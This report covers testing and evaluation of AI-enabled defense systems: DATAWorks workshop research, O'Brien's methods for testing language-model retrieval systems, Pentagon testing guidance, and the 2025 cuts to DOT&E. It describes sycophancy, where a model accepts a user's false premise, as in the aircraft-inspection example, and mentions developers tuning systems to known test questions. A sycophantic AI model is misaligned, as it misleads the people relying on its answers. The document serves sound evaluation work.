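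A model can be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated in particular conditions. Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer for each of 200 images, 100 taken by day and 100 at night. If it gets 95 of the day images and 65 of the night images right, it is correct 80% of the time overall, and its expected calibration error is zero. But an operator who relies on the 80% figure at night will trust the model too much. Testers need to measure calibration separately for each condition that matters, which requires enough images from each.

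### Software settings, small computers and attackers

A model's results also depend on the software that runs it. In the 2024 special issue, Justin Krometis of Virginia Tech described three examples, one each from numerical prediction, reinforcement learning (in which a program learns from rewards) and image classification. In each, Haman and Das report, an obscure setting or a bug in a software library dramatically changed how the model behaved or performed. Testers therefore need to record the versions and settings of the software as well as the model, because otherwise the system they approve may differ from the one they tested.

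Developers sometimes change a model to fit it onto a small computer. Matthew Wilkerson and colleagues at Fayetteville State University and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory did this with ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. They applied static quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, and then ran the model on a desktop PC, a small computer mounted on a drone and another built into a robot.

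The model shrank by about 74%, with minimal effect on accuracy. That reduction is about what one would expect, since quantization commonly replaces 32-bit numbers with 8-bit ones, which saves at most 75% of the space. The average time to process an image fell by 56% to 68%, so the computers could process roughly two to three times as many images in the same period. Even with similar average accuracy, the two versions may fail on different images, so a team that has tested the original should compare the answers image by image before relying on its earlier results.

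At West Point, Karly Parcell, Brian Choi and James Starling modified YOLOv5, a model that finds objects in images, to detect soldiers and weapons in surveillance footage. Their version performed significantly better than the original and had a higher true positive rate for people and guns, meaning it found a larger share of those present. The researchers expect it to reduce the need for human monitoring. The true positive rate alone cannot support that conclusion because it does not account for false alarms, which could give operators more work.

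ResNet50 dates from 2015 and YOLOv5 from 2020, so the accuracy results are now mostly of historical interest. Many developers have since turned to general models that accept images and text and answer in sentences. These models don't have to choose from a fixed list of labels, so testers must decide what counts as a correct answer before calculating calibration. Compression is still useful because drones carry computers with limited memory and power.

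None of these accuracy tests involved an opponent. In the 2023 special issue, Michael Smith and colleagues at Sandia proposed evaluating systems with embedded machine learning as a red team would, by playing the attacker. Evaluators would look for ordinary cyber weaknesses around the model, gaps in its performance, and inputs an attacker could design to fool it. This approach tests more than average accuracy, but if the evaluators find no weaknesses, they have shown only that their own attacks failed.

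### How much notional cases and stock models can show

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) supports part of the objection that invented systems and off-the-shelf image models reveal little about real weapons. It states that measurements of a model are valid for operations only if the data represent the conditions in which people will use it. The Pentagon's research and engineering office, USD(R&E), adds that machine learning lacks an underlying theory that would let testers extrapolate. A high score on satellite photographs is therefore poor evidence of how a model will perform on images from a missile's camera.

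Brian Vickers and colleagues at IDA had made a related criticism in their 2023 briefing *AI + Autonomy T&E in DoD*. They wrote that tests of AI often emphasize the accuracy of the algorithm over the performance of the whole system, which they thought might be adequate for some uses but not for many complex ones. They also warned that traditional operational tests could miss new kinds of risk.

Miller and Ausman used a notional case to demonstrate how to apply test methods while large questions about operational testing of AI remained open. Skurikhin and colleagues similarly wanted to show how to assess the confidence of models that otherwise give only a single answer, which limits their use in critical missions. Secrecy probably matters too, since speakers in an open session can hardly present a weapon's failure rates.

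These are good reasons for teaching a method with a safe example. The formula for calibration error is the same for a satellite photograph and an image from a missile's camera, but the error has to be measured again on the missile's images. To do that, a weapons program needs labeled images from its own sensor, taken in the weather and terrain where the weapon is likely to be used, including examples of what an enemy might do to deceive it.

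## 2025 and 2026: language models and a smaller Pentagon test office

Language models were only a small part of DATAWorks in 2024, but a systematic account of how to test them came out of the next workshop, held at IDA on April 22–24, 2025. DOT&E's table of the 2024 talks seems to have no public counterpart for 2025 or 2026, so it is hard to tell from public documents whether AI's share rose above the 2024 figure of 18 talks out of 63.

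The best evidence for the 2025 workshop is the papers that followed. *Data-Centric Approaches to T&E from DATAWorks 2025* (Stricklin and Nilsen, 2025) introduces seven articles from the workshop. One is about testing systems built on language models, and two are about other kinds of machine learning. The other four cover ammunition sampling, fault trees, digital twins and the validation of a statistical model called a Gaussian process. The seven articles are a poor sample of the three-day program because speakers choose whether to write one.

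In one of the machine learning articles, Francesca McFadden of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, has several models vote on an answer and gives more weight to those that are competent on the given input. In the other, Natalie Klein and colleagues at Los Alamos use neural networks to predict the chemical composition of the Martian surface from the Curiosity rover's data. The networks give a range as well as an estimate. The team checked how often the 95% ranges contained the true value, and also how wide they were, because very wide ranges would nearly always contain the true value but would not be useful.

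DATAWorks, which by then covered more than statistics, announced four themes for its April 21–23, 2026 workshop: improving the quality of testing, sharing tools and methods, testing "emerging and prevalent technologies", and program evaluation. Autonomy and AI-enabled systems were one of seven topics under the third theme. The organizers' outline agenda listed 17 open sessions and five open mini-tutorials but no speakers or titles, so it doesn't show how many talks were about AI.

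### What can change a language model's answer

Karen O'Brien argues in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (2025) that the way universities and companies test large language models falls short of the statistical standards DOT&E expects. The article is one of the seven from DATAWorks. O'Brien also prepared a talk with the same title for a 2025 analytics conference, and described the testing of language models in its abstract as "the wild west". O'Brien worked for the Army as a civilian for 20 years and was a chief evaluator at its evaluation center before moving to Modern Technology Solutions, a contractor.

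The article assumes a common design called retrieval-augmented generation. The user types a question, or prompt. Software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages, and the language model writes an answer from them. A wrong answer can therefore come from the search, the documents or the model. O'Brien advises testers to first get a diagram of the system, then treat every component and connection as a possible source of test questions.

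O'Brien then sorts the factors that might affect the result. Users differ in experience, expertise, workload and deadlines, and their prompts may contain jargon, typing errors, several instructions at once or requests for forbidden information. Testers can measure the effect of typing errors by writing each prompt with and without them.

Tasks range from looking up a definition to weighing conflicting advice. O'Brien suggests ranking them by mental difficulty and testing each category separately. Laboratories may want to know whether language models reason, but a military tester's more practical question is how well the system helps people with tasks that require reasoning. Testers can answer it by comparing users' success and speed with and without the system.

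Real military files also cause problems because they include bad scans, tables, footnotes that interrupt a sentence and slides whose colors carry meaning. Some are obsolete, and some contradict each other. Testers can add "distractor" documents, such as a superseded regulation, to see whether the system relies on them. Small changes to the software around the model can also noticeably alter performance, so O'Brien recommends keeping the system unchanged during a test and repeating the test after updates.

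The last group, answers, is a little muddled because it combines the number of documents an answer must draw on, which testers can choose in advance, with the answer's correctness and consistency, which are results.

O'Brien admits that testers cannot cover all these factors even in a simple system. The article's tables list eight factors for prompts and 18 for documents. With only two levels each, those 26 factors make 2²⁶ combinations, or about 67 million. A much smaller test plan would be justified if the factors had simple effects, but nobody has established that for language models. O'Brien surveys other people's research instead of reporting an experiment, and the article does not rank the factors, despite the phrase "that Matter Most" in its subtitle. Testers still have to choose which factors to test, with help from people who know the task.

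### False statements and missing answers

Developers train many language models partly on people's ratings of their answers. People tend to like agreement, so this training can produce sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user who is wrong. To measure the problem, O'Brien recommends including enough prompts of four kinds: those whose correct answer is "no", those that contain a false statement, those with negations such as "except", and those that cannot be answered from the documents.

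Suppose a regulation requires an inspection every 100 flight hours, and a mechanic asks, "Since inspections are due every 150 hours, when is the next one for an aircraft with 400 hours?" A sycophantic system would accept the wrong interval and answer 450, while a good one would correct it and answer 500. Testers should also ask the question with the correct interval, because otherwise a system that contradicted every user would get a perfect score.

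To test whether a system responds with "I don't know" or something similar when it should, O'Brien has testers list topics that they have deliberately left out of the documents and that the system should therefore not answer questions about. Here, too, testers need answerable questions for comparison. A system that always responds "I don't know" is useless, but it will score 50% if half the questions have no answer in the documents.

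In another test, which O'Brien takes from Laban and colleagues (2023), the tester asks "Are you sure?" after an answer and sees whether the system changes it. If ten right answers become wrong and ten wrong ones become right, accuracy stays the same even though the system has changed 20 answers, so testers should count the two kinds of change separately.

Many customers ask for a system that always gives the same output for the same input. O'Brien is less concerned about this because a topic can have many good summaries. Differences in wording do little harm as long as the system does not alternate between acceptable and unacceptable answers.

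### Benchmarks and automatic grading

A benchmark is a prepared set of questions with a scoring method. O'Brien accepts that benchmarks are useful for comparing models and likens them to developmental testing, but does not think an operational test needs one. High scores on reasoning benchmarks often do not predict how well a system will support real work. The questions may also be in a model's training data, in which case the score partly measures memory. O'Brien suggests that testers examine a benchmark's quality before using it, and write their own questions to avoid this contamination.

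O'Brien points out that testers can recover the high cost of a good test by reusing it after each update. That works only while the questions stay private, because developers can tune a system to questions they know.

Grading is expensive as well, so many developers have a second language model grade the answers. O'Brien considers this suitable for simple questions with only one right answer, but prefers a jury of human experts for summaries and other tasks that require judgment. Such a jury could adapt the scoring methods from studies published by the BBC and the Columbia Journalism Review.

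### How many prompts are enough

O'Brien asks testers to plan for adequate statistical power but gives no worked figure. Suppose an office wants to know whether a new version of a system is better than the old one. The old version answers 75% of prompts acceptably, and the office wants an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 90%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. The usual normal approximation gives the number of prompts for each version:

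n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.90 − 0.75)² ≈ 97

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The terms in the second bracket are the variances of a single pass-or-fail result for each version. With 30 prompts per version instead of 97, the chance of detecting the improvement would be about one in three.

Detecting smaller improvements takes far more data. Telling 90% from 85% takes about 683 prompts per version. The office would also need more prompts if it wanted a separate result for each kind of task. Six kinds at 97 prompts each would take 582 prompts per version.

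O'Brien stresses that this sort of calculation assumes the trials are independent and interchangeable. To keep them independent, testers should start a fresh session for each prompt, or the model may draw on earlier questions and answers. Trials that mix easy lookups with difficult summaries are not interchangeable. Their average depends on the mixture, and an office with harder questions will see worse results. Asking one prompt 97 times measures only the system's consistency on that prompt.

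An automatic grader also makes mistakes, which increases the number of prompts needed. Suppose it passes 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. The better version's 90% then appears as 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 82%, and the other version's 75% appears as 70%. The gap shrinks from 15 points to 12, and the office needs about 195 prompts per version, twice as many as before. Human experts disagree with each other too, so a jury reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

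### Which of O'Brien's warnings still hold

Much of O'Brien's evidence comes from studies of models released in 2023 and 2024, and some of it is now dated. O'Brien writes, for example, that developers had trained most commercial models only on text. The leading models now also accept images, but they may still misread them, so O'Brien's advice to test with real pages, including their maps and diagrams, still applies.

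O'Brien cites Berglund and colleagues (2023) on the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on "A is B" might be unable to answer a question that gives B and asks for A. But models could work out the reverse when the statement was in the prompt. A retrieval system puts passages into the prompt, so the effect should be weaker there, although the search might still miss a passage when the user reverses the question.

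### The Pentagon's own guidance

*DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on December 9, 2024, sets out procedures for operational and live fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live fire tests examine how much damage a weapon does and how well vehicles and crews survive attacks. DOT&E produced the manual, and it was approved by the office's director, Douglas Schmidt, who had given the DATAWorks keynote on AI that spring. O'Brien reads this manual, along with a companion manual and instruction, as restating the office's long-standing demand for scientific test design.

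Two guidebooks cover developmental testing. The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering issued one on AI-enabled systems in February 2025, and the Department of Defense issued one on autonomous systems in September. The second presents its advice alongside several older policies, including the directive on autonomy in weapons and separate instructions on simulations and cybersecurity, so a team testing an armed drone has more than one document to satisfy.

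Jordan and Sparrow (2025), in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, explain that the Pentagon's instructions and manuals set high-level requirements, while its guidebooks supply the detail. Their briefing covers data checking, synthetic data, how AI might change testing, and how much of a model's inner workings testers can see. It also covers the plan for how troops will use the system, which matters because a model that is safe as an adviser may be unsafe when it acts alone.

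Sara Jordan and David Sparrow work for IDA. Sparrow had warned in 2018 that traditional statistics could not guarantee adequate coverage of an autonomous system's behavior. In the June 2025 briefing, they asked people to give feedback on the AI guidebook and take part in a second version, so IDA was helping to develop the guidance as well as teach it, although the guidebook's title page lists only the Pentagon office. Jordan, Sparrow and colleagues also appeared in a webinar on the subject with staff from MITRE, another nonprofit that runs research centers for the government. In November, Jordan and Sparrow were due to teach a half-day tutorial on testing AI-enabled systems, according to ITEA's *2025 Symposium Agenda* (2025).

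### The order to shrink DOT&E

On May 28, 2025, five weeks after the workshop, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to DOT&E. The office was to keep 30 civilian and 15 military posts, with at most one member of the Senior Executive Service, the government's top civilian grade. The Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) put the office's senior executives on leave immediately and gave the office seven days to send layoff notices to the civilians it would not keep.

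News organizations disagree about how many people worked there before. A defense official told DefenseScoop that the office had 94 staff, 82 of them civilians and 12 military. CBS News put the civilians alone at 118. The higher figure may include vacant posts, though neither outlet explains the difference. On paper, the civilian workforce fell by 63% or 75%, depending on which figure is used, while the military allocation rose slightly.

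Hegseth also ended contractor support for the office, which affected more people. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025) estimates that 100 to 200 contract staff were involved and gives June 3 as the deadline. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the office could ask for some contractors back later.

Hegseth's reasons were speed and cost. An internal review had found redundant and nonessential functions that hampered the department's "ability to rapidly and effectively deploy the best systems to the warfighter", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025). Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year, about four fifths of the $377 million that CBS News gives as the office's annual cost. If 52 civilians left and each had cost $250,000 a year, the saving would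 be $13 million, so nearly all of the $300 million would have to come from contracts and other spending.

Critics replied that the money paid for independent judgment. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* argues that a smaller office can oversee less, and that faulty weapons will eventually cost more than the cuts save and put troops in danger. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, connected the order with the Pentagon's contracts for four commercial AI models. In the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, she took the cut as a sign that the department wanted to adopt AI faster, without the rigorous checks in place since the 1980s.

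Auditors have since collected some evidence on these predictions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO 2026), which investigates federal spending for Congress, found that the changes had reduced DOT&E's capacity to oversee testing of the 173 weapons programs on its list in 2025. Staff told the auditors that they had been given more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They saw a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings.

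That testimony comes from people with an interest in a larger office, and it describes a risk without giving an example of a weapon that failed. Still, it is hard to dispute that cuts of this size reduced the office's capacity. DOT&E also shortened its oversight list in 2025, but the auditors attribute this to several factors, so the list's length is not a reliable measure of the order's effect.

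### Effects on IDA and on the workshop

IDA lost work immediately because the order covered its support for DOT&E. In an internal letter quoted by CBS News, the institute told staff that it had faced months of uncertainty but had considered such an outcome an "unlikely event". CBS News could not find out how many IDA employees the order affected or which projects had stopped.

The auditors found one practical consequence, a work stoppage on a support contract that disrupted DOT&E's access to test data. GAO also notes that the office relies on a data repository managed by IDA, and asks Congress to consider whether the Pentagon needs its own. The two findings are probably connected. Testers of AI systems need old results to compare with new ones after every update, so losing access to a repository could do more harm than it would for a weapon that stays the same.

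IDA continued some of its work on testing AI. Jordan and Sparrow gave their briefing on the AI guidebook on June 30, almost four weeks after the contractors' deadline. The guidebook belongs to the developmental testing office, which the order did not cover.

DATAWorks also survived, at least up to the announcement of the 2026 workshop. The editorial *Continuous Agile Development and Field Testing of Autonomous Systems*, published in the ITEA Journal in March 2026, lists IDA as the site of that year's workshop and DOT&E as still one of its four organizers. The organizers had already appointed two editors for the resulting papers, including Justin Krometis of Virginia Tech, who had shown how obscure software settings can change a model's behavior.

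As of December 2026, there seems to be no published evidence that the order changed the workshop's program or attendance. If attendance did fall, travel rules could explain it equally well. Federal travel money was already in doubt before the order, and ITEA (2025) reported that senior leaders had advised it to expect the same travel restrictions for another three to four years. The association was planning more events for local audiences. Relying on a local audience is easier for a workshop held a few miles from the Pentagon than for one in Nevada.
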